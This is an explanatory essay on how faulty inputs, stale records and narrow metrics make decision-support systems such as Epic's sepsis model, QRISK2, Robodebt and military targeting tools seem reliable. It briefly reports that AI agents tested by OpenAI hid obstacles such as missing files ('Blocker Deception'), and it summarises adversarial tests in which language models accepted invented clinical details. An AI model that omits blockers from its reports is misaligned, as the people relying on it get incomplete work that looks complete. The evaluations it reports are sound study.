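# How bad data and wrong metrics make AI decision-support systems look reliable

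## What a decision-support system does and how its health is measured

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, an alert or a recommendation about a case. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, and welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate. Police forces and armies use them too. The person using the system formally decides whether to follow its output, but can seldom redo the calculation, and so has to trust the data that went into it and the performance figures that came with the product.

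### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious. Many get it from a model made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records and had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The model runs inside the record system these hospitals already have, and Dutta and colleagues think it may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care.

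The first of the two versions, from 2018, is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input (a piece of data about the patient) by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small to prevent the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The second version, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its 66 features, which Epic selected from 900 candidate variables, include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and drugs given. A hospital can retrain this version on its own past patients. Both versions give every patient a score from 0 to 100 and update it every 15 minutes.

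Health care organizations have been slow to replace the old version. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organizations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August 2025, 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, which Epic provided.

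### From a patient's record to a published figure

A decision-support system turns a patient's recorded data into inputs, computes a score from them, and sends an alert if the score crosses a threshold. A person responds to the alert, the outcome is recorded, and a journal article reports a performance metric. An error at any of these steps carries into the later ones.

A decision-support system starts with what staff write down. *The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020), from the UK's Government Data Quality Hub, lists problems that tend to occur in any large organization's records. People mistype entries, leave fields empty or enter the same thing twice. Later, someone may link a record to the wrong person, a system change may make old and new entries inconsistent, or a correct entry may go out of date.

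The recorded data then have to be converted into inputs. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, Dutta and colleagues matched each feature Epic had specified to its local equivalent, and filled in "room air" where the record held no value for oxygen delivery. That is a sensible guess for most patients, but if a patient is on an oxygen mask that nobody has charted yet, it replaces a sign of serious illness with a normal value.

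The score can be unreliable or missing. Epic advises against relying on version 2 in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 30% of sepsis cases had already met the criteria for sepsis during that period. The score is also easy to misread, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

The next step is to set the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. Each health system chooses its own. Epic suggests 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of cases at each of their four sites, and it ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that used 37 when it needed 14 would miss many more patients than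 it expected, and no error message would warn it.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) describe a principled way to set a threshold in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their example model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Operating extensively on every woman whose estimated risk is above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries wanted thresholds from 5% to 40%, because they weighed unnecessary operations against missed cancers differently. This method needs a real probability, which the Epic score is not, so a hospital first has to find out from its own patients what risk a given score corresponds to.

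More can go wrong between the alert and the treatment. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours, and Tuttle and colleagues point out that an early false alarm can then silence a correct one later in the stay. An alert that gets through is supposed to get the patient antibiotics and fluids sooner. A false alert, Patel and colleagues write, can lead to needless tests and antibiotics and avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff who keep getting false alerts stop paying attention.

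Finally, in large studies, a computer determines from the record which patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ dysfunction together with a body-fluid culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured or treated is therefore counted as not having it. The analyst must also choose how to turn these outcomes into a metric, for example by counting one score per hospital stay or every score. Tuttle and colleagues found that this choice greatly changes how well the model appears to perform.

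### What "good data" means

Standards bodies divide data quality into dimensions. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026) describes 19, but four recur across the frameworks it compares: accuracy, completeness, consistency and currentness. The international standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024) lists the same four, together with credibility, among its inherent characteristics of data.

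Accuracy is the degree to which data match the true value. A charted heart rate of 110 is accurate if the heart was beating at 110. Data are complete if every expected field has a value, and consistent if they do not contradict each other. A chart is inconsistent if it lists a patient as discharged on Monday but gives a blood pressure for Tuesday. Currentness is often called timeliness. *Building a Foundation for High-Quality Health Data*, a Belgian study of several hospitals, defines timeliness as the extent to which data are promptly processed and up to date.

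Data can score well on one of these qualities and badly on another. The Government Data Quality Hub gives the example of a school with 300 pupils that has collected emergency telephone numbers for 294 of them. The field is 98% complete, but any number of the 294 may be wrong. The school can compute the 98% from its own files, but it would have to call the parents to check accuracy. Similarly, a hospital can find missing and contradictory entries with a database query, but someone has to compare a thermometer with a better one to learn whether it reads correctly. The Belgian study assessed completeness and consistency, the two dimensions that the literature uses most and has the most statistical methods for. A favorable data-quality report may therefore cover mainly the dimensions that are easy to check.

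How good data must be depends on its use. A blood pressure reading taken in the morning is fine for a research database, but a sepsis score calculated at midnight may need a newer one.

### The basic metrics, from one table

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 turn out to have sepsis. A model sorts all 1,000 into three bands and assigns each band a risk of sepsis.

| Score band | Stated risk | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Observed share with sepsis |
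|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Middle | 10% | 15 | 285 | 5% |
| Low | 2% | 5 | 570 | 0.9% |
| All | | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Suppose the system alerts only for the high band. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 60% (30 of 50). Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 90% (855 of 950). Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are right, is 24% (30 of 125).

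All three figures change with the threshold. If the system also alerts for the middle band, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity drops to 60% and PPV falls to about 11%. PPV also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where sepsis is half as common, the original threshold would give a PPV of about 13%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The table has 50 patients with sepsis and 950 without, which makes 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. The patient with sepsis is in the higher band in 34,200 of them. In another 9,975, both patients are in the same band, and each of these ties counts as half by convention. The AUROC is therefore (34,200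 + 4,987.5) ÷ 47,500, or 0.825.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and this model is poorly calibrated. It predicts a 48% risk for a group in which 24% had sepsis, and a 10% risk for a group in which 5% did. Its predicted risks for all 1,000 patients add up to about 102 cases, twice the real number. The AUROC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of their tumour model's probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk seem safe, yet leave the AUROC unchanged. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show by itself that a model is useful.

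### Running software, matching predictions, better decisions

People who call a decision-support system healthy may mean that the software runs, that its predictions match recorded outcomes, or that decisions have improved since it was introduced. Different people usually check these three things, using different tools, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the next.

An IT department monitors whether the servers are up, how fast they respond and how many requests fail. In *Evaluation Blindness*, the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj (2026) observes that these figures measure whether the system responded, but not whether the response was any good. For example, if a software update cut the link to the oxygen readings, a sepsis model that fills gaps with "room air" would still run normally and produce a score every 15 minutes, but its predictions would be worse.

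Predictions can match outcomes without helping anyone. The clearest example is a silent trial, in which a system runs on live data while its output stays hidden from the people who make decisions. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 this way. They could measure its AUROC, PPV and calibration, but no clinician saw a score, so no patient's treatment changed. Accurate predictions can also do little good after launch if staff ignore the alerts, or if most alerts concern patients a doctor has already started treating.

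Whether acting on the alerts would do good also depends on how harmful the errors are, which none of the metrics above measures. In the invented table, the high band has 95 false alerts and 30 correct ones, a little over three to one. If staff treated everyone flagged, the alerts would leave a hospital better off if it was willing to accept nine needless treatments for each needed one, and worse off if it would accept only two. Van Calster and colleagues therefore separate clinical utility from statistical performance, and hold that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to claim that a model can guide decisions.

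There is much less evidence about the Epic model's effect on outcomes than about its predictions. Epic (2021) announced that an independent study had found faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes with its sepsis warning system. Five years later, Dutta and colleagues counted only one study of the model that suggested better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues (2023). It found that the odds of dying in hospital of sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues see a high potential for bias in that result. The study identified patients through billing codes, and a hospital in the middle of a sepsis campaign notices milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if nobody lives longer. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters but did not set out to measure the model's effect on mortality.

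### Failures that no measurement in use can show

Bajaj formally defines the worst case, in which a system fails while every figure about it looks normal. The paper's term for this is "evaluation blindness", though "undetected failure" is a plainer name. The definition comes from work mainly on language models, but it applies to any monitored system.

Let M be the set of all measurements in use, each with a known range of values when the system works properly. For any state s of the system, let δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. An undetected failure is a state in which the system is failing and δ(s, M) = 0. If M stays fixed, the expected time to detect such a failure from the measurements alone is infinite. People can find it only by adding a measurement, reviewing the outputs by hand, or noticing the harm elsewhere.

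Bajaj then considers every measurement that the operators could build from the signals available to them, a larger set called M\*. The blindness is incidental if some measurement in M\* would reveal the failure but nobody has installed it. The lost oxygen readings are an example, since a daily count of empty oxygen fields would expose them within a day. The blindness is structural if even M\* would not reveal the failure, so that δ(s, M\*) = 0, and the operators then need a new source of information. The patient with sepsis whom nobody cultured or treated comes close to this. The record shows no sepsis and the model gave a low score, so every metric that compares the two counts the case as a success. Only a physician's fresh review of the chart, or a later event such as a death, would reveal the missed sepsis.

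The line between the two is less firm than the notation suggests, because it depends on which signals count as available. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a coding error in a popular library for training language models. The error corrupted training runs while all the training curves looked healthy. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj leaves that specification out of M\*, although anyone could have read it.

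## Incorrect inputs and the confident outputs they produce

All of a model's information about a patient comes from its inputs. If a nurse charts the wrong blood pressure, the model computes a score from that value, and the result looks like any other score.

### A probability that assumes its inputs are true

A risk model estimates a conditional probability, P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the probability of the outcome Y among patients whose inputs have the values x. This probability takes x as given and does not account for the chance that x is a typing error. A stated risk of 4% therefore means 4% if the inputs are right.

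An invented model with a single input shows how much depends on that condition. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests kidney trouble. American laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and a healthy adult has about 1.0. Suppose a logistic regression estimates the risk of a serious complication like this:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × creatinine in mg/dL

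The formula p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the log-odds into a probability. A patient with a creatinine of 1.0 has log-odds of −3.2 and a risk of about 4%. At a creatinine of 4.0, the log-odds are −0.8 and the risk is 31%.

Many countries measure creatinine in micromoles per litre, and in that unit the healthy patient's 1.0 mg/dL becomes 88.4. If 88.4 reaches the model without conversion, the log-odds come to 66.72, and the patient's calculated risk falls short of 100% by about one part in 10^29. A simple range check would catch this error, because a creatinine of 88.4 mg/dL is far above anything doctors see in practice.

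If a patient's creatinine is 4.0 but the result has not come back from the laboratory, the software fills the gap with a normal value of 1.0, and the model puts the risk at 4% instead of 31%. Both the filled-in value and the risk look ordinary and would pass a range check. The unit error produced a much bigger mistake in the output, but the filled-in value is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to question it.

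A confidence interval around the 4% would not help, because the usual interval reflects how much training data the model's weights are based on. Most patients in that data would have had a creatinine near 1.0, so the interval would be narrow at that value.

The effect of an incorrect input also depends on the type of model. In a logistic regression, a more extreme input always moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Decision trees, like those in version 2 of the Epic model, only compare an input with a series of cut-offs. A tree would put 88.4 in the same branch as the highest creatinine values in its training data and give the healthy patient the same risk as the sickest ones. That risk would still be badly wrong, but staff would be less likely to notice it than a risk of 100% because it is believable.

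### Which input errors leave a trace

| Error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Someone types a creatinine of 1.4 as 4.1 | Another reading that disagrees |
| Wrong unit or code | A weight of 154 pounds goes in as 154 kilograms | An impossible value, or an odd total across many patients |
| Missing value filled by default | The software enters 1.0 for a test without a result | The original blank, if the system keeps it |
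| Record joined to the wrong person | One patient's chart shows another's blood test | A conflict with the patient's age, sex or history |

The typing error in the first row raises the invented model's predicted risk from 5% to 33%. Both creatinine values are plausible, so only the laboratory's report or a second test would show which is right.

Unit errors are easy to spot when the units differ by a factor of 88, but pounds and kilograms differ by a factor of only 2.2. If a patient who weighs 154 pounds (about 70 kilograms) is recorded as weighing 154 kilograms, the entry looks plausible because some patients do weigh that much. Wrong codes are even harder to spot in a single record, because they are usually valid codes. They may show up in totals, though. For example, a practice whose records list no smokers probably has a coding problem.

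A default fill is different because the software starts with an empty field, which is direct evidence that the value is missing. Storing the 1.0 without marking it as a guess erases that evidence. The "room air" entries at Mass General Brigham were also default fills.

Suppose 1,000 records show a creatinine of 1.0, but a laboratory measured only 500 of those values and the software filled in the rest. Of the 500 patients with filled values, 400 really have a creatinine of 1.0 and 100 have 4.0. The average risk in this group is then 9.3%, more than twice what the model reports. Filling the blanks with the group's true average creatinine, 1.6, would raise the model's estimate only to 6.2%, because risk rises faster at higher creatinine levels.

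A second input that records whether anyone measured the creatinine would help more. The model could then learn that patients without a measurement have a 9.3% risk, though it still could not tell which 100 of them were in danger. Researchers have developed many ways of training models on defective data, and Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues offer a taxonomy of them in *Handling imperfection*. But a method can allow for a defect only if someone has marked it or has some idea of how often it occurs.

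A record joined to the wrong person may leave no trace of the error. Every value is a real measurement from a patient, so it passes a range check, and the values from one blood test are consistent with each other. If the two patients are men of the same age with similar histories, nothing in either chart looks odd. The mistake gives one patient a result that is not his and may deprive the other of one he needs.

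### Errors in training data and errors in the data being scored

Bad inputs can enter when developers train a model or later, when the model scores new cases. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (Mohammed et al., 2025) tests these separately by putting errors into the training data alone, the test data alone, or both. The test data stand in for the cases a system scores in use. The researchers degraded the data along six dimensions of quality and measured the performance of 19 popular algorithms, which sort cases into categories, predict a number, or group similar cases together.

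All three set-ups occur in practice. A hospital that trains a model on messy old records and cleans up its live data has errors only in its training data. If a company trains a model on curated research data and a hospital runs it on everyday charts, the errors are only in the cases being scored. A hospital that trains a model on its own records and keeps charting the same way has errors in both.

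Errors in training data change the model's weights, which slightly affects every later prediction. Random errors in an input usually weaken its apparent link with the outcome. For example, if a fifth of the creatinine values in the training data belonged to other patients, a high creatinine would look less dangerous than it is. Random errors can also partly cancel out over many thousands of records.

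An input error in a case being scored doesn't change the model's weights, but it affects that case's score in full because there are no other cases to average it out. The patient whose creatinine of 4.0 was entered as 1.0 gets a risk of 4%, however large and clean the training data were.

Errors in both places can be the most deceptive combination, as the 1,000 records above show. About 66 of these patients will have the complication. The invented model, which reflects clean data, predicts only 39, and a hospital that compared the two numbers would notice the gap. If the hospital instead trains a flexible model on its own filled-in records, that model will assign a risk of 6.6% to a recorded creatinine of 1.0. It will correctly predict 66 cases among the 1,000 patients, and its calibration will look perfect. But the 100 patients with a true creatinine of 4.0 will be hardly better off, because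 their stated risk will rise only from 3.9% to 6.6%, when their true risk is 31%.

Injected errors are also easier to study than natural ones, because researchers can compare the corrupted data with the clean original. A hospital has only the data with errors, and these are often concentrated in particular patients. For example, a blood result is more likely to be missing for someone who has just arrived in an emergency than for someone who has been on the ward for three days.

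### QRISK2 and the wrong codes

A fault in English general practice shows how long a mapping error can last. Many practices keep their records in SystmOne, software from The Phoenix Partnership (TPP). SystmOne had a built-in version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) explains that patients with a high score can get treatment such as statins, which lower cholesterol.

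Medical records store diagnoses and habits as codes, which the software translates into the calculator's inputs. In April 2016, TPP found errors in this translation, according to a letter to practices from David Geddes, the health service's head of primary care commissioning. For example, if the software overlooked one of the codes for diabetes, it would treat some diabetic patients as not having the disease and give them too low a risk. If it mistook a family history of diabetes for the disease itself, the risk would be too high. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, confirmed that patients may have received scores that were too high or too low.

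In May 2016 practices had to stop using the QRisk2 calculator. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reported that the regulator, the MHRA, estimated the fault could have affected 35% of practices since 2009. A month later the MHRA announced that the problem was fixed, and Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) put the number of patients affected at up to 270,000.

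The MHRA called the overall risk to these patients low. That is plausible, since doctors are supposed to use the score as one part of a wider assessment, and many errors would not have changed the treatment. If a practice offers statins above a risk of 10%, a patient whose score drops from 25% to 22% will still be offered them, but one whose score drops from 11% to 8% may not be.

Doctors could hardly have noticed the fault from what happened to their patients. The calculator predicts risk over the next ten years, and the errors may have gone back only seven. A heart attack in a patient with a score of 8% would not show that the score was wrong, because about 8 in 100 such patients would be expected to have one. Studies of QRISK2's accuracy would not have exposed the fault either if they tested the formula without TPP's translation of the codes.

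Correcting the software left in place the decisions doctors had already made with it, so practices had to review thousands of patients who were taking statins, or not taking them, partly because of a wrong score. Geddes told practices that the health service would audit this extra work at a sample of them and consider compensation. The incident also made others more cautious. Ardens' *QRISK3 calculator*, a support page from a company that makes tools for general practices, cites it when discussing whether to build the next version of the calculator into medical-record software.

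### Robodebt and the average fortnight

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme produced false debts, even though the tax records it started from could be entirely correct. Many Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. As the legal magazine LSJ describes, an automated process compared the annual figures with the welfare agency's records and averaged the annual income into fortnightly amounts. The scheme then calculated a debt from the difference between this average and the income people had reported while receiving payments, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

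In an invented example, a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then returns to university, earns nothing, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13, correctly reporting zero income each time. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. Averaging her annual income of $26,000 over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only $100. The calculation therefore finds an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, and she gets a demand for $5,200 although she owes nothing.

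In effect, the scheme treated fortnightly income as a missing value and filled it with the average. That is correct only for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that a steady income was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It was especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

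An ordinary data-quality audit could have rated the tax records highly for accuracy, completeness and consistency. They were still the wrong data, because they showed annual income and the benefit rules were based on fortnightly income. The amount of debt raised did not measure the scheme's success either, since every false debt increased it.

The person receiving the demand was in the best position to see the mistake, but had to prove it. Townsend, a critic quoted in LSJ, says the scheme effectively moved the burden of proof from the welfare agency to recipients. A former student might need payslips from several years earlier to show which fortnights she had worked.

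*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for an inquiry, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging. The commission's final report found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's summary, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In the report's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian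 Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

QRISK2 and Robodebt were both fixed calculations. QRISK2's developers had used patient data to build its formula, but the calculator in SystmOne did not learn from new patients, and Robodebt's averaging involved no machine learning. Incorrect inputs affect learned models in the same way, because a typical risk model is also a fixed formula once training is over, and that formula includes no check on whether its inputs are true.

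Incorrect inputs are in some ways a worse problem in a learned model. Anyone can divide an annual income by 26 to see what Robodebt did, but no nurse can check a score from version 2 of the Epic model that way. Developers may also retrain a learned model on records that contain the error, which builds the error into the weights.

### False details in the text that language models read

One might expect language models to handle incorrect inputs better than a logistic regression does, because they can respond that a laboratory test does not exist.

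In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how often six language models repeated or elaborated on a false detail in a patient case instead of questioning it. They wrote 300 short cases and had physicians validate them. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*.

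The models did this in 50% to 82% of cases. Respan's *Clinical AI hallucination*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the average was 65.9% and fell to 44.2% when the researchers added a one-line caution to the prompt. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, did not help. The drop after the caution suggests that the models could often detect a dubious detail but did not do so by default.

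It is unclear how these rates carry over to real records. Invented terms are rare in hospital charts, and an ordinary error, such as another patient's allergy, is harder to detect because the allergy is real and the sentence makes sense. On the other hand, the researchers put a false detail in every case, so the rates do not measure how often a model would mislead a doctor in normal use.

Omar and colleagues addressed part of this in a larger 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Besides the invented cases, they used social-media discussions and real hospital discharge notes with a single false recommendation inserted, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports that false statements in professional clinical language were particularly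 likely to mislead the models. This is a problem for decision support because staff write medical records in that style.

Most of the logical fallacies that the researchers added to the false claims made models less likely to accept the claims, but an appeal to authority made models more likely to accept them. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study. Another follow-up, a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, found one such exception. GPT-5 accepted the invented details in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o, according to Respan. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these rates are weak evidence of how its newest ones behave.

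More recent evidence concerns missing inputs to language models that work as agents, which open files, run software and report what they have done. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", and a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* refers to "known obstacles".

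In the creatinine example, the logistic regression received a 1.0 and had no sign that a result was missing, whereas an agent that gets an error message when it tries to open a file of blood results does have that sign. If it then summarizes the patient's kidney function from the rest of the chart without mentioning the error, the doctor gets a document that looks complete. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions.

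## Stale data: records that were right once

Unlike a typing error, a stale record starts out right and becomes wrong later, because the facts change and nobody updates the file. For example, a patient's chart may list a blood thinner that she stopped taking in March, and in June a dosing tool still reads it as a current prescription. To catch the error, someone has to ask her whether she still takes the drug.

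The relationships a model has learned can also become outdated, even when every input is current and correct. If most feverish patients had bacterial infections when developers trained a model, it will misjudge a ward full of people with a new virus. The hospital then has to retrain the model or change how it uses the score.

Reference data, the past cases used to test a model, also go out of date. A hospital that tested a sepsis model on its 2019 admissions could have rerun the test in April 2020 and got the same AUROC, because neither the model nor the cases had changed. That figure would have been correct for 2019, but not necessarily for 2020. If a model and its test cases come from the same period, rerunning the test will not show that either is out of date.

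### Why ordinary checks pass a stale record

A stale entry passes a format check, which compares it with a pattern such as the number of characters in a postcode, and a range check, which compares it with an upper and a lower limit. It met both rules when it was new and has not changed since. It also passes a completeness check, because the field is filled in. It may pass a consistency check too, if the other records are equally old or if someone copied them from it.

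Checking an entry against its source document can make matters worse. If a clerk correctly copied a tenant's address from a signed form and the tenant has since moved, an auditor who checks the form will confirm the old address. Measuring how promptly staff enter data does not help either, because the address becomes wrong when the tenant moves, however quickly it was entered.

An entry's age is the best clue inside the database that it may be out of date, but only if the database stores when someone last verified the fact. If it instead stores when someone last saved the record, correcting a spelling mistake can make an address that nobody has confirmed since 2016 look as though it dates from last week.

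### A simple model of decay

Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at a constant rate r a year, and that a record never becomes right again once it is wrong. In a short time dt, a share r × dt of the records that are still right becomes wrong. The share still right, p, therefore follows dp/dt = −rp, and after n years it is

p = exp(−rn)

The table gives the share of records that are wrong at three invented rates.

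| Rate of change | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% a year | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% a year | 18% | 63% | 86% |

If 3% of recorded facts change each year, about 26% of ten-year-old records are wrong. The figure is below 30% because some facts change more than once, and their records were already wrong after the first change.

The model can also be used to estimate how many outdated records a second source would expose. Suppose a reviewer compares the ten-year-old records with photographs taken two years ago. About 21% of the facts changed before the photographs were taken, so the two sources disagree and the reviewer can see that something is wrong. Just under 5% changed afterwards, so the sources agree on something that is no longer true. The comparison cuts the hidden errors from 26% to about 5%. Comparing the records with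 the original ten-year-old photographs would have exposed none of them. If the reviewer marked every record as verified today after checking it against the newer photographs, its apparent age would drop to zero, even though those photographs are two years old.

Facts change at different rates. Suppose that a tenth of them change at 30% a year and the rest never change. The average rate is again 3% at the start, but after ten years only 9.5% of the records are wrong instead of 26%. All of those errors are in the tenth that changes, where 95% of the records are now wrong. An organization that cannot recheck everything should therefore start with the facts that change quickly and the facts where an error would do the most harm, though these may not be the same facts.

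### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, had created the target coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

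The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public account of what went wrong therefore depends heavily on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, gives a minimum of 157 dead, including 123 children, but the same page also gives a count of 152. CNN still cited the state media's figure in July.

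The military's record of the site was once correct. In 2013 the school and the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps were part of the same compound, according to Straight Arrow News, and by 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the dividing walls were completed in 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

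An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in 2019. The remark was in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database, and it never reached commanders, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. Over the following years, staff reviewed the same building several more times without updating the database. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target and asked what procedure follows when an analyst raises a concern (Kaine, 2026). When a review renews a record's status without new evidence, the record looks better supported than it is.

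It is unclear which images the reviewers saw. The Bloomberg report, citing the New York Times, says targeting officials used imagery nobody had updated in seven years, and The Free Press Journal adds that these images did not show the school. Seven years before the strike was 2019, but commercial images already showed a playground in 2018. Either the military's images were older or less clear than the commercial ones, or they showed signs of a school and nobody acted on them.

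The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual input. The US Government Accountability Office described it in 2020 as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update several thousand outdated North Korean targets in MIDB.

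Analysts ran out of time to update the intelligence on Iran, so they refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed locations largely unverified, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, a summary of CNN's reporting. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Checking mobile sites first makes sense if the aim is to hit what is still there, since a missile launcher, unlike a building, can move overnight. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct. In Minab, the missiles hit the intended building, but the information about who was inside was outdated.

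### The age warnings and the Maven system

The military's target-development platform included alerts for users to re-verify outdated information, but senior commanders set the alerts aside, according to sources cited by CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

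If it is correct, Minab was not an undetected failure in Bajaj's sense, because people could see that a measurement had left its normal range. The alerts may still have been hard to use. If much of a target list is more than ten years old, much of it will carry an age alert, and the alert doesn't show which sites have changed. Commanders struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and to act on the alerts they would have had to recheck every flagged site or strike fewer targets.

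Centcom prepared its target lists with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs to help staff choose targets and coordinate operations. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that work on target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The Minab site was entered in Maven under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it appeared among the system's recommended targets for the first day.

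Officials involved in the investigation said some Centcom personnel relied too much on AI, expecting Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Software that combines 150 inputs may appear to compare them too, but it can combine data without checking how old they are. Even a thorough comparison would have missed the analyst's remark if the tool that held it was not among the inputs.

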